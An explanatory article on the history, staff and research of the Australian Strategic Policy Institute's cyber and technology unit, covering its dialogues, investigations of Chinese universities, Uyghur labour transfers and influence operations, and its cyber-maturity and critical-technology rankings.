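# The International Cyber Policy Centre of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute: history, staff and research

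## Founding, leaders and staff, 2013 to 2026

The International Cyber Policy Centre (ICPC) was the cyber and technology unit of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. ASPI opened it in August 2013 to study cybersecurity policy and bring officials and companies together on the subject. The unit later became known for research on Chinese technology firms, online disinformation and emerging technologies. It is now ASPI's Cyber, Technology and Security Program (CTS Program).

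The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 and owns the company outright. The Minister for Defence appoints its governing council, which includes one nominee of the Leader of the Opposition, according to ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025). Under its charter, the institute is meant to offer the government an alternative source of advice on defence and strategy, feed public debate and train specialists. Its chairman and executive director wrote in ASPI's *Annual Report 2018–2019* (2019) that the institute takes no corporate views, and its papers carry a notice that the opinions belong to their authors, so the centre's researchers did not speak for the government.

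### Why ASPI opened a cyber centre

ASPI published on cybersecurity for years before it had a unit for the subject. *ASPI's decades*, a retrospective in its online journal The Strategist, starts in 2008, when Australia's first national security statement put electronic security among the country's top priorities. Alastair MacGibbon argued in an ASPI paper that policy had fallen behind the public's use of technology and criminals' abuse of it, partly because the government trusted industry to regulate itself. In 2011, Andrew Davies surveyed the field and judged that the government had begun to catch up, but only after repeated intrusions into official and commercial networks.

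The alliance with the United States brought the subject into defence policy. At talks in San Francisco in 2011, the two governments agreed to consult each other if a cyberattack threatened the territory, political independence or security of either. The agreement left open what counts as an attack. Lydia Khalil pointed out that an intruder can use the same method to copy files from a network or to disrupt it, so the method alone does not show whether an intrusion is espionage or an attack. ASPI held a conference of Australian and American experts on cyber conflict in Washington in 2011.

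Peter Jennings, then ASPI's executive director, and Tobias Feakin, a senior analyst, thought the discussion of cyber policy in Australia left most people out. Officials debated it among themselves, often at a highly classified level, and the wider debate in civil society was in practice limited to people with deep technical knowledge. Jennings and Feakin also saw no centre in Australia or Asia that studied the "rules of the road" for states online, or the confidence-building measures that might support those rules, such as regular contact and exchanges of information to make misunderstandings between states less likely. Companies and civil society run most of the internet, so they wanted business to have a voice in the rules from the start.

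Feakin, the first director, announced the centre on 1 August 2013 in The Strategist's *Launching the ASPI International Cyber Policy Centre* (2013) and gave it four aims:

- to raise public understanding and debate on cybersecurity in Australia and the Asia–Pacific
- to give innovative policy advice on cyber issues
- to host Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues in the region
- to keep different levels of government, business and the public in a sustained conversation

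A Track 1.5 dialogue mixes officials with outside experts, while in a Track 2 dialogue nobody takes part as an official. Half of the aims concern meetings, and none concerns a particular country. But Feakin was thinking about China, and his paper *Enter the Cyber Dragon* dates from the same year, according to a later piece in The Strategist.

ASPI and the Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, scheduled a launch forum for the next day on how economic productivity and cybersecurity could grow together. Four of the eight panellists were officials: David Irvine of the domestic security service ASIO, John Lawler of the Australian Crime Commission, Tony Sheehan of the Attorney-General's Department and Tim Morris of the Australian Federal Police. Gary Blair represented the bank and Feakin represented ASPI. The other two were members of parliament from opposing parties, Malcolm Turnbull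 and Gai Brodtmann. After becoming prime minister, Turnbull announced the centre's best-known dialogue and later gave its director a government post. Brodtmann later chaired ASPI's council.

Jennings called the centre ASPI's first major expansion as a think tank. ASPI itself wrote the account of the centre's origins, for an anniversary. The four aims it gives were not revised in hindsight, since the 2013 launch post lists them in almost the same words.

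### The directors

Feakin had joined ASPI in 2012 to direct its national security programs, and ran the centre alongside them. The centre's early team was small. An ASPI report on a cyber dialogue from the end of his time there lists two colleagues, the principal analyst Liam Nevill and the analyst Zoe Hawkins, who both worked on domestic and international cyber policy. In those years the centre published an annual report comparing how well Asia–Pacific governments managed cyberspace. The 2016 edition took twelve months of research, according to the policy library APO.

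In November 2016, three years after the centre's launch, the Turnbull government named its founder, Feakin, as Australia's first ambassador for cyber affairs, to start in January 2017. The Australian Foreign Minister's joint release, *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs*, described the post as a principal initiative of the government's $230 million Cyber Security Strategy. Feakin had sat on the panel of experts that supported the review behind that strategy. He has since left the ambassadorship. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London lists him as a senior associate fellow in its profile, *Dr Tobias Feakin*.

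Fergus Hanson succeeded him and was in the job by 2017. According to KAS Australia's *The Convergence Puzzle*, a collection on German and Australian cybersecurity, Hanson had been a diplomat at the Australian embassy in The Hague, a program director at the Lowy Institute in Sydney and a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and had written the book *Internet Wars*. He had also led the creation of two funds against modern slavery for the philanthropist Andrew Forrest. Danielle Cave became his deputy. Under them, the centre turned towards investigating China. Hanson argued in March 2020 that simply looking at what the Chinese government said and did had produced remarkable empirical research.

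Under Hanson, the centre had friction with the Australian government, which owns ASPI, as well as with Beijing. In 2018 he published *Preventing Another Australia Card Fail*, a report on digital identity, which lets people prove who they are online without showing their documents again to each service. The title refers to a national identity card that an Australian government proposed in the 1980s and had to abandon. The Digital Transformation Agency, the federal body responsible for the government's identity scheme, said the report contained factual errors, and Hanson defended it. ASPI's annual report for that year still listed digital identity among the subjects of its expanded cyber research.

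Hanson was still director in March 2020, and in 2021 he and Cave convened the first Sydney Dialogue, ASPI's technology summit. Alex Caples led the renamed unit after Hanson and before James Corera. An ASPI podcast introduces Caples as Director of Cyber, Technology and Security in an interview with a senior Home Affairs official about ransomware and critical infrastructure law. By 2024 Caples was directing the summit instead, and conducted the first interview in a series that The Sydney Dialogue (2024) published before that year's meeting.

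*Curbing the cost of cybersecurity fragmentation* (Hogeveen, Priyandita and Corera, 2025) lists Corera as director in August 2025. By mid-2026 ASPI listed him among its former staff. The unit has also had deputy directors for parts of its work. Bart Hogeveen was deputy director for policy, and RUSI's *Mike Bareja* lists Bareja as a deputy director too. Bareja has worked for more than 15 years on national policy involving both technology and security.

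### Staff and the change of name

The centre grew fast under Hanson. *Cyber Maturity in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Hanson, Uren and colleagues, 2017) was the fourth annual comparison of the region's governments. Its six authors did not include Nevill or Hawkins. The report covered 25 countries and examined their laws and governance, policing of cybercrime, the role of their armed forces, and how far business and society took part in cyber policy.

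ASPI's organisation chart for 30 June 2019 shows twelve people at the centre, a little over a fifth of the institute's 55 staff. The centre has been described as ASPI's largest unit, and the chart confirms this for 2019. The professional development team, which trained public servants and military officers, had nine people, five of them part-time. The defence strategy team, which covered the subject ASPI was created to study, had seven. Several other research programs had one named person each.

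| Date | Staff of ASPI as a whole |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2019 | 55 |
| 30 June 2023 | 67 |
| 30 June 2024 | 67 |
| 30 June 2025 | 66 |

The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from ASPI's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2024). The institute grew by about a fifth between 2019 and 2023 and then stopped growing. The number of staff in Canberra fell from 58 in June 2023 to 50 in June 2025, while the number in Washington, elsewhere in Australia and overseas rose from 9 to 16.

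These figures cover all of ASPI, so they don't show whether the cyber unit kept its lead over the others. Single projects give some idea of its scale after 2019. *Funding and team* (ASPI, 2022) lists a project team of eight, including Jacob Wallis, Ariel Bogle and Albert Zhang, for a March 2022 online investigation into information operations, which are coordinated and usually concealed efforts to shape opinion, often through networks of false accounts.

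That project still listed the ICPC as its contact, while the annual report for 2023–24 had a chapter entry for the Cyber, Technology and Security (CTS) Program. ASPI therefore changed the name between March 2022 and June 2024. The new name fitted the work staff were already doing. By 2025 the CTS Program had researchers working on satellite analysis, surveillance, disinformation, critical technologies, internet safety and China, as well as the cyber policy work that Feakin began with.

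Some of the people on the 2019 chart stayed for a long time, or stayed connected:

- Fergus Ryan, an author of the 2017 comparison, has worked mainly on Chinese technology and online influence. He was a senior analyst in the CTS Program in December 2025.
- Tom Uren wrote on offensive cyber capabilities, the means by which states attack or disrupt other people's networks. He had moved to a non-resident senior fellowship at ASPI by 2024.
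- Alex Joske studied the Chinese military's ties with foreign universities.
- Nathan Ruser examined India's airstrikes of early 2019 on a suspected militant training camp in Pakistan. His article drew more than 50,000 unique views, one of three that pushed The Strategist's readership to a record that year.
- Bart Hogeveen built up the centre's training work with foreign governments and became ASPI's director for Europe.

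In 2013 the centre's founders wanted a place where officials and executives could talk, but by 2025 the centre needed recruits who could collect and process data at scale. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied how Chinese AI systems affect human rights in a paper titled *The party's AI*, and their team included a data scientist, Stephan Robin, and a data researcher, Shelly Shih. Bethany Allen headed China investigations and analysis, and Nathan Attrill was a China analyst.

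### Dialogues, training and secondments

The most prominent of the meetings Feakin promised in 2013 was the US–Australia Cyber Security Dialogue. Turnbull announced it on a visit to Washington in January 2016 and gave ASPI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the job of convening it. Feakin co-chaired the first round. According to The Strategist, he reasoned that governments could not treat cybersecurity like older security questions, because foreign states also targeted companies for intellectual property that would help their own industries. He therefore thought company representatives and academics had to take part alongside officials.

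The dialogue became a regular event. Senior delegations from both countries met in San Francisco in early 2019. ASPI's annual report dates the meeting to February in one passage and to 7 March in another. A separate cyber dialogue with Taiwan took place the previous October. Both were among the ten international dialogues ASPI helped organise that year, most of them on defence or on relations with a single country. ASPI also held smaller closed meetings, including one in 2016 where the Army and others discussed how land forces should adapt to cyberspace. That meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it.

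The results of such talks are hard to measure from outside because the conversations that matter stay private, but the training work is better documented. Hogeveen originated ASPI's work on putting international cyber norms into practice, according to *Bart Hogeveen*, a speaker profile from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS. These norms are expectations about how states should behave online, and a government can act on them only if its officials know what the norms require. The Australian and British foreign ministries supported a project to teach the subject through workshops in the countries of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The project was planned to run from February 2019 to March 2021. The first workshop, in Kuala Lumpur in April 2019, had 18 representatives from 10 countries. By 2025 the CTS Program had a standing team for workshops, training programs and large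 exercises.

The centre also continued its related policy research, which drew less attention than the China investigations. In 2025, as part of a partnership with Microsoft, Hogeveen and colleagues compared cybersecurity rules in Australia, Japan, South Korea and Indonesia. They found that the four countries agreed on principles but differed in the details of implementation. A company that works in all four must meet different requirements for the same product, which they argued diverts money and attention from security itself.

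Technical agencies appeared to cooperate better than lawmakers did. The three counted 34 public advisories on hackers' methods and security practice, issued between January 2023 and July 2025, that involved at least one of the four countries. Nearly all also involved an American agency. They proposed modest remedies, such as a shared vocabulary and common thresholds for reporting an incident. The study is the kind that the centre's founders, including the business partner, had in mind in 2013.

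Governments also seconded staff to ASPI as a whole, not only to its cyber unit. Eight visiting fellows worked there in 2023–24, including officials from Australia's departments of Foreign Affairs and Trade, Home Affairs and Defence, and from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Others came from Japan's National Police Agency and the US Army War College. One secondee, Christopher Taylor of Foreign Affairs, headed an ASPI program on statecraft and intelligence. The secondments bring ASPI expertise that it could not easily hire, and the departments become closely acquainted with an institute whose charter requires it to offer them an alternative view.

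The Sydney Dialogue was much larger than the centre's earlier meetings. The centre's staff had the idea in 2018, when they thought governments and international forums were paying too little attention to emerging technologies. Foreign Minister Marise Payne announced the event in December 2020, and The Strategist's *Introducing a new global technology initiative* (2020) stated the aim of making it the world's leading summit on cyber and critical technologies. In *Foreword*, their introduction to the first summit's collection of essays, Cave and Hanson (2021) wrote that the summit was needed because new technologies had always been disruptive, but great-power competition made their stable development harder. ASPI scheduled later summits for September 2024 and December 2025. The guests are ministers, officials, technology executives and civil society groups, with an emphasis on India, Japan,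 Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

### The AI program of 2026

Artificial intelligence took up more of the Sydney Dialogue each year, and in 2026 ASPI gave the subject its own program, apart from the CTS Program. Hollingworth (2026), in *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges*, reported the launch on 31 July. The program's first leader was David Wroe, a resident senior fellow who also convened the Sydney Dialogue. The program covered competition between states over AI, international standards, cyberattacks that use AI, the resilience of infrastructure and supply chains, and the use of AI in defence.

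On 14 September ASPI held a one-day AI masterclass in Canberra. The agenda, in ASPI's *TSD Artificial Intelligence Masterclass 2026*, included panels on the global state of AI, on building an Australian AI industry, and on AI security and safety. Andrew Charlton MP, Senator Tim Ayres and Ann O'Leary of OpenAI each had a session to themselves. The organisers worried, among other things, about whether Australia and its neighbours would be able to keep using the most capable models, which other countries build.

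By early October ASPI was recruiting a senior analyst or head for the program. ASPI's *Job Ad* described the masterclass as a strong foundation for the new program, though the masterclass had grown out of the Sydney Dialogue. The research agenda was by then more specific than at the launch. It included how to combine innovation with safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend), the contest between the United States and China, and Australia's place in the AI supply chain, including data centres. The successful candidate would also have to raise outside funding for the work.

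ASPI lists a China and AI Policy Centre within the program on its website. ASPI's research on the subject predates the centre, as the CTS Program published the study by Ryan and colleagues in December 2025. An ASPI analyst who previously covered Chinese AI for the China Media Project also writes AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on developments in China's AI industry at home and abroad.

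## Investigations of Chinese companies, universities and online influence

The centre's research on China relied on publicly available material, such as company records, state media, procurement notices and satellite images. Much of it was in Chinese and scattered across the websites of universities and local governments, so much of the work was finding and connecting it. The centre also built a database, Mapping China's Technology Giants, which it put online in 2019 to show where large Chinese technology firms operated abroad, including their research laboratories, data centres and undersea cables.

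ASPI believes this kind of work has influenced policy. The Strategist noted that the US government designated the battery maker CATL and others as Chinese military companies after years of research by ASPI and similar bodies. The timing is consistent with ASPI's view, but it doesn't show how much Washington relied on ASPI.

The centre's best-known studies tried to show, for example, that a civilian university served the military or that workers in a shoe factory had not freely chosen to be there. Such claims are harder to establish than the location of a company's offices.

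### Rating universities by their military ties

In 2018 the centre reported that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had sent more than 2,500 scientists to foreign universities in a decade, some of them under civilian cover. Joske (2019) argued in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that many of the concerns about these scientists now applied to China's civilian universities too, because of military–civil fusion, a policy of using civilian institutions to build up the armed forces.

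The tracker is a public database that opened in November 2019 with 159 institutions. Joske's team rated 92 of them "very high risk". Of these, 72 were PLA institutions, security agencies and state arms conglomerates, whose role was already clear. The 87 civilian universities in the database were harder to judge. The team rated 20 of them "very high risk", 23 "high" and 44 "medium" or "low".

The Chinese state licenses defence research, which creates records that researchers can trace. Universities need security credentials to take part in classified weapons projects. The credentials have three tiers, which roughly match top secret, secret and confidential. More than 150 universities held credentials by late 2017, and the team found eight with the top tier. The defence industry agency, SASTIND, also approves fields of defence research at universities and signs agreements with other government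 bodies to develop them. The team found 101 agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities, and 57 of the agreements dated from the previous five years.

The team counted 53 defence laboratories that the Ministry of Education had approved at 32 universities. Earlier researchers had not studied this type of laboratory. The laboratories' English names usually contain no clue to their defence role beyond the term "B-category", so a foreign partner could easily miss it.

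The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, had several kinds of links to the defence sector. SASTIND and the Ministry of Education signed three agreements to expand its defence role, and a military electronics conglomerate became one of its supervisors in 2006. It had at least seven defence laboratories. About 30% of its research spending in 2015 went on defence, and 16.4% of the graduates who found work in 2017 joined the defence sector. In 2012 the US government listed the university as an alias of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Joske concluded from this listing, rather than from Chinese records, that the university had acted as a proxy for the weapons program.

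ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) explains how the analysts turn such facts into a rating. For each institution, they fill in a matrix of risk factors, including its defence laboratories, its supervising agency, its ties with the arms industry and any known espionage cases. They calculate a rating from the matrix and make some adjustments case by case. Shanghai University is in the high-risk group partly because of its links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China seas. Each entry explains its rating, but ASPI's account of the method gives no weights for the factors, so it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a university has a certain laboratory than why it is rated "high" and not "medium".

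Joske told Times Higher Education that the tracker's main purpose was to help universities understand their Chinese partners. The Australian Research Council (ARC), which awards public research grants, started consulting it in July 2020, according to an answer in Parliament of Australia's *Question on notice no. 307* (2021). Times Higher Education's *Australia beefs up research grant security checks* describes how the ARC scanned each batch of proposed grants for "sensitivities" by looking for the applicants and their institutions in sanctions lists, newspapers and the tracker. An ARC manager explained in The Canberra Times' *Government admits to keeping sensitivity files on academics* that the council's staff were experts on academic excellence, not national security.

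### The 32 academics and the apology

In August 2020 Joske published *Hunting the phoenix*, a report on how the Chinese Communist Party recruits scientists abroad. It covered 600 overseas recruitment stations and more than 200 recruitment programs, of which the Thousand Talents Plan is the best known. Joske described these efforts as widely associated with misconduct, intellectual property theft or espionage, and estimated that they involved at least 500 or 600 people at Australian universities.

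A few days later The Australian, a national newspaper, published the names and photographs of 32 academics. It alleged that they had joined the Thousand Talents Plan or registered intellectual property in China. The list was the newspaper's own, though its reporters cited ASPI's report and interviewed Joske.

The ARC wrote to universities the next day. Pearls and Irritations' *Undue influence*, a hostile account of the affair, reports that the letter mentioned the academics' connections with Chinese universities that ASPI rated as high risk, and linked to the tracker. At a Senate hearing that October, the ARC's chief executive acknowledged that universities did not consider ASPI's research a good source.

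The ARC's inquiries found very little. By June 2021 it had closed 30 of the 32 cases, and an official told senators that it had identified no national security issues, though she left open whether there were issues of other kinds. According to the written reply in Parliament of Australia's *Question on notice no. 309* (2021), the council later resolved all 31 cases that involved people named on its grants, and acted on three issues concerning two researchers. Laurenceson (2022), who directs the Australia–China Relations Institute in Sydney, presumed that these issues were about conflict-of-interest declarations.

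ASPI also apologised in 2020 to a researcher whom *Hunting the phoenix* had wrongly connected with the Thousand Talents Plan and China's defence industry. The error was not in the tracker, which rates institutions rather than people.

In *We've got you on file*, Kim Carr, the Labor senator who had questioned the ARC, likened its files to McCarthyism. He also pointed to ASPI's disclaimer that a listing is not evidence of wrongdoing. ASPI now describes the tracker as a tool for judging institutional relationships, not for profiling individuals, and says it is "not a blacklist".

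Laurenceson argued that the evidence did not justify the level of alarm. The head of ASIO, Mike Burgess, said in October 2020 that membership of the Thousand Talents Plan was not in itself a problem, and in March 2021 that his agency knew of no breaches of the law on defence technology exports. The number of new ARC Discovery grants involving Chinese collaboration fell to 23 in 2022, from an average of 61 over the previous three years, though the pandemic may explain part of the fall.

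These facts count heavily against the newspaper's charges, but less against the tracker. Joske worried that ordinary, lawful collaboration could strengthen the Chinese military, and a finding that nobody broke the law does not rule that out. Still, for a grant agency, a link to a university that the tracker rates as high risk is a reason to ask what the joint research is about, but little more by itself.

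The same difficulty arose in 2026, when an arrangement between the Australian National University and Shandong University was cancelled. ASPI had warned that Shandong had links to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. Sun (2026) objected that the arrangement was mainly for education and developing talent, not sensitive research, and that Australia was blurring the two. ASPI's own guidance allows for this objection, suggesting that a small college planning a summer language course would worry less about a partner's military ties than a large research university should.

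### From Xinjiang to a shoe factory

China has detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities in camps in the Xinjiang region since 2017. *Uyghurs for sale* (Xu, Cave and colleagues, 2020) is about Uyghurs whom the government sent to work elsewhere in China. It identified 27 factories in nine provinces that had used these workers since 2017, and estimated that at least 80,000 were sent out of Xinjiang between 2017 and 2019. The factories claimed to be in the supply chains of 83 well-known brands.

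One of the factories, Qingdao Taekwang Shoes in eastern China, belongs to a South Korean group. The evidence that the state sent workers there is a press release in which a local government committee reported the transfer of 9,800 Uyghurs in more than 60 batches since 2007. Transfers to this factory therefore began ten years before the mass detentions. In January 2020, about 600 minority workers from Xinjiang were there, most of them Uyghur women from two southern prefectures. Nike was the factory's main customer and took more than seven million pairs of shoes a year.

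Chinese sources also describe some activities inside the factory. Local officials publicised the opening of a night school in June 2019, where the workers studied Mandarin, sang the national anthem and received "patriotic education". At the opening, an official urged them to identify more strongly with the state. The factory also had an office where officials held "heart-to-heart" talks with workers.

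Xu and colleagues relied on a Washington Post reporter who visited the factory to describe conditions outside its gates. Her article, *Uighur Muslims sent to work in Chinese factory that supplies Nike* (Fifield, 2020), described watchtowers with cameras and high barbed-wire fences. The workers could walk in the surrounding streets, but police monitored their movements with facial recognition cameras. According to The China Project's *More than 80,000 Uyghurs in coerced labor across China*, one worker told Fifield that they could walk around but could not go back to Xinjiang on their own.

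Coercion is the part that Xu and colleagues had to infer. They compared what they found with the International Labour Organization's indicators of forced labour, which include threats, isolation and limits on movement. They then added evidence about the transfer system as a whole:

- The Xinjiang government paid local governments and private brokers a price per head to organise the work.
- One government minder accompanied every 50 workers.
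- A central database held each worker's medical, ideological and employment details.
- In some cases, officials in Xinjiang watched the workers' families at home.

Anyone who refused a job also faced the threat of detention. Under those conditions a worker's agreement would mean little, even if she gave it willingly, which makes the inference of coercion persuasive. But the inference is about the system as a whole, and Xu and colleagues wrote that they could not confirm that every transfer was forced.

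The evidence for the list of 83 brands is weaker than the evidence about Nike. It comes from published supplier lists, media reports and the factories' own claims about their customers, and factories have an obvious reason to advertise famous customers. The list also mixes direct customers with companies further along the supply chain, which might not have known.

The team wrote to all 83 brands before publication. Adidas, Bosch and Panasonic replied that they had no direct contracts with the suppliers concerned, but no brand could rule out a link further down its supply chain. In a statement quoted by The New Daily (2020), Abercrombie & Fitch said it had decided in 2019 to stop buying from one spinner and did not believe it used the two other factories ASPI had linked to it. Nike later said that Taekwang had stopped hiring from Xinjiang in 2019 and that an audit had found no workers from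 the region still there.

Beijing denied any commercial use of forced labour from Xinjiang. State media described the transfers as voluntary, and the official justification was poverty relief.

*An obliteration of ASPI’s ‘Uyghurs For Sale’ report*, published in Pearls and Irritations, argues that ASPI mistook a Xinjiang high school for a re-education camp because a 2018 satellite image showed fences inside the grounds, and that the fences had gone by 2019. Nathan Ruser, who co-wrote the report, complained about the first version of this critique, and the critic responded with a longer one. The removal of the fences doesn't settle what the site was in 2018, since a camp can close or change its use, but fences alone are weak evidence of a camp. The objection matters for the claim that some workers came straight from detention, but it doesn't affect the Taekwang case.

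Later findings supported the report's general picture more than its details. In July 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 11 Chinese companies over abuses in Xinjiang. Xu and colleagues had named several of them, but the department may have used their report. Tomoya Obokata, the UN special rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery, concluded in 2022 that it was reasonable to believe forced labour had occurred among minorities in Xinjiang. Peter Varghese, who reviewed public funding of strategic research for the Australian Government in 2024, called the Uyghur work "a textbook example of the sophisticated use of open sources". ASPI's former head quotes the remark in *The “Kill-ASPI” Review for the Australian Labour Government*, an otherwise angry response published by Defense.info.

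### The accounts that Twitter removed

In August 2019 Twitter announced that it had removed 936 accounts belonging to what it called a Chinese state-backed operation against the Hong Kong protest movement, and it released their posts. Starting from that attribution, the centre's Tom Uren, Elise Thomas and Jacob Wallis analysed about 3.6 million tweets in *Tweeting through the Great Firewall* (2019).

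The researchers sorted the accounts by what each had posted over time and in which languages. Many had been spam or marketing accounts, posting in languages such as Indonesian and Portuguese, before they began posting about Hong Kong. The researchers inferred that the operators had acquired old accounts in a hurry. In the same data, they also found an earlier campaign against Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman in exile.

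In 2020 Twitter gave the centre early access to a second dataset of 23,750 accounts and 348,608 tweets. In *Retweeting through the Great Firewall* (2020), Wallis and colleagues plotted the posts by hour and day and found that activity followed office hours in Beijing and dropped at weekends. The tweets were mostly in Chinese and mainly about the Hong Kong protests and Guo, with less on COVID-19 and Taiwan. Most of the accounts had no followers.

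The accounts in the 2019 release had posted an average of nearly 4,000 tweets each, compared with about 15 in the later release. This fits the researchers' view that the first group were old accounts with a long commercial history, and suggests that the second group were largely disposable.

Timing and repetition are good evidence of coordination, and regular office hours suggest that people were doing this as a job, but these patterns are poor evidence of who employed them. Beijing shares its time zone with Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore and Perth, and private contractors also keep office hours. Twitter had better evidence. It reported in 2019 that some accounts had connected from unblocked IP addresses in mainland China, where the government blocks the service for ordinary users. Outside researchers did not get the login records behind that finding, so they could test whether the content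 was consistent with Twitter's attribution but could not reproduce the finding. They also saw only the accounts Twitter had caught, so the data are a poor guide to the size of the whole operation.

### The limits of open sources

After the tracker appeared in 2019, some of the Chinese government and university pages it cited vanished. ASPI had tried to archive its sources, and it keeps the dead links in place because some were the last public evidence of facts such as a university's security clearance. An expansion in September 2025 added detail on more than 60 institutions, and monthly updates followed in 2026. According to ASPI's *Major Expansion*, access to the updated version now requires a paid licence, with the entries for three institutions free as samples. This limits how many outsiders can check the research.

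The method also favours secretive universities, because one that hides its defence laboratories and graduate employment figures gives analysts less to count and may look less risky than it is. ASPI warns that institutions missing from the tracker may still present a risk.

The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* reports that leading Chinese universities have greatly expanded research partnerships with Russian institutions since 2019, and raises the concern that this could indirectly help Russia's war in Ukraine. Joint research agreements can show that the partnerships exist, but an investigator would need evidence from inside the laboratory or from the weapon to show that a result was used in a Russian weapon.

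Chinese officials' boasts also need to be read with care. Local governments publicised the transfers of Uyghur workers because Beijing treated them as a success, and senior officials held up Taekwang as a model. Their admissions about the state's role are believable, since they had no reason to invent it, but their numbers are less reliable because officials who want to please their superiors have good reason to inflate them.

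## Rankings, publication counts and tests of AI models

Besides investigating companies and universities, the unit has scored governments on cyber policy and later counted scientific papers and tested AI models.

### Scoring governments on cyber policy

*Cyber Maturity in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Feakin, Woodall and Aiken, 2014) scored 14 countries in the region and added the United States and the United Kingdom as benchmarks. "Maturity" meant having laws, policies and organisations for cyberspace that worked in practice. The assessment covered government, the armed forces, business and public awareness, and used only public sources.

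Weisser Harris, Wallace and colleagues, in *Global Overview of existing national cyber capacity Assessment Tools (GOAT)*, explain how the scoring worked by the last edition. Experts from government agencies and the private sector rated the importance of each of ten indicators from 1 to 10, and ASPI averaged their answers to get the weights. ASPI's researchers then gave each country a score from 0 to 10 on every indicator. The total was a percentage of the highest possible score, with *w* for the weight and *s* for the score:

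total = 100 × Σ(*w* × *s*) ÷ Σ(*w* × 10)

Australia scored 75.8 in 2014, behind the United States (86.3) and the United Kingdom (81.2) but first among the countries in the region itself. Computerworld's *Australia needs effective government cyber policy leadership* (2014) gives some of the reasons it did not score higher. The Abbott government had abolished the post of National Security Adviser the previous October, which left it unclear who led cyber policy, and the planned Australian Cyber Security Centre was not yet running. Most of the government's schemes for business were also one-way, although the article praised a voluntary code under which internet providers alert customers whose computers are infected.

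The experts set the weights, but the authors decided how many points to deduct for a missing adviser. The *Index of Indices*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists nine indicators in the first edition. If all nine had carried equal weight, one point on one indicator would have changed a country's total by 1.1, and five such changes would have closed Australia's gap with the United Kingdom. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. Embassies could check the facts in their country's profile, which helps prevent errors but doesn't settle whether to give a six or a seven.

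Relying on public sources also caused problems. RNZ's *Defence ill-prepared for cyber attacks* (2015) reports that the second edition described the details of New Zealand's military cyber capability as difficult to discern. As in the universities tracker, secrecy can distort a rating.

Australia slipped to fifth in ASPI's index in 2015 even though its score rose, because other countries were putting policies into practice faster, according to The Strategist's *Cyber maturity in the Asia–Pacific 2015* (2015). By 2017 it was equal second with Japan, according to The Canberra Times' *Australia ranks second in defence think tank's cyber security report*. The ITU's worldwide index put Australia seventh that year, four places lower than in 2014, iTnews' *Australia drops four places in UN cyber security top ten* reports. The positions aren't directly comparable because the two indexes cover different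 countries, but Australia rose in ASPI's index and fell in the ITU's over the same three years. ASPI stopped publishing its index after the 2017 edition, while it waited for new funding and reconsidered what research to produce.

### How the Critical Technology Tracker works

The Critical Technology Tracker, which ASPI launched in March 2023, replaced marks out of ten with a count of scientific papers. It ranks countries by their share of highly cited research in each technology. ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026) credits Jamie Gaida, Danielle Cave, Fergus Hanson, James Corera and Stephan Robin, all former staff, with major contributions to building it. Jennifer Wong-Leung, who wrote the 2024 report with Robin and Cave, now leads the work.

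The staff first write a search query for each technology and run it in Web of Science, a large database of scientific publications. The research arm of Australia's Defence Department shared material in 2022 that helped them design the searches. The wording of the query matters because it determines which papers are counted as part of the field. A broad query for machine learning will include papers that merely use it, and a narrow one will miss papers that describe it in other words.

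According to ASPI's *Methodology*, the team then drops book reviews, letters and retracted papers. Because older papers have had longer to collect citations, it compares each remaining paper with others from the same year and keeps the most cited 10%. The 2024 update, which covered 21 years, started from 6.8 million papers.

The team then divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and each author's share among the institutions and countries the author lists. Otherwise a paper with dozens of authors would count dozens of times.

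Suppose a paper has four authors, of whom two work in country A, one works in country B, and one has posts in both A and C. Each author gets a quarter of the credit, so country A receives two quarters and half of another, or 0.625 of a paper, while B receives 0.25 and C 0.125. Suppose also that the search finds 10,000 papers over five years, so that 1,000 count as high-impact. If A's credit for those 1,000 adds up to 480 papers and B's to 150, A has 48% of the high-impact research and B, in second place, has 15%.

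ASPI also rates the risk that the leading country will monopolise the technology. The risk is "high" if that country has at least three times as much research as the second country and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. It is "medium" if the country has at least twice as much research and at least five of the institutions, and "low" otherwise. In the invented example, A has 3.2 times as much research as the second country, so the risk would be high if A had eight of the top ten institutions, medium if it had seven and low if it had four.

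ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (2023) covers technologies that matter to the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had 73.3% of the high-impact research on detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons, compared with 14.1% for the second-placed country. It also had nine of the top ten institutions in that field.

ASPI acknowledges that counting institutions involves some judgement. In 2024 the team split the University of California into its campuses and the Indian Institutes of Technology into separate institutes, but merged several American health institutes into one. A single campus is less likely to reach the top ten than the whole university was, though a very large university might take several places once split. Such decisions can change a monopoly rating but not a country's share of the papers, so the share is more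 reliable.

### What the tracker has found

| Update | Technologies | Papers published | China first in |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 44 | 2018–2022 | 37 |
| August 2024 | 64 | 2019–2023 | 57 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 2020–2024 | 66 |
| 2026 | 74 | 2021–2025 | 69 |

ASPI kept adding technologies, so the rows don't form a single series. The best comparison is within the 2024 update, which applied one method to the same 64 technologies over two decades. China led in three of them in 2003–2007 and in 57 in 2019–2023. Wong-Leung, Robin and Cave wrote that China and the United States had "effectively switched places", according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*.

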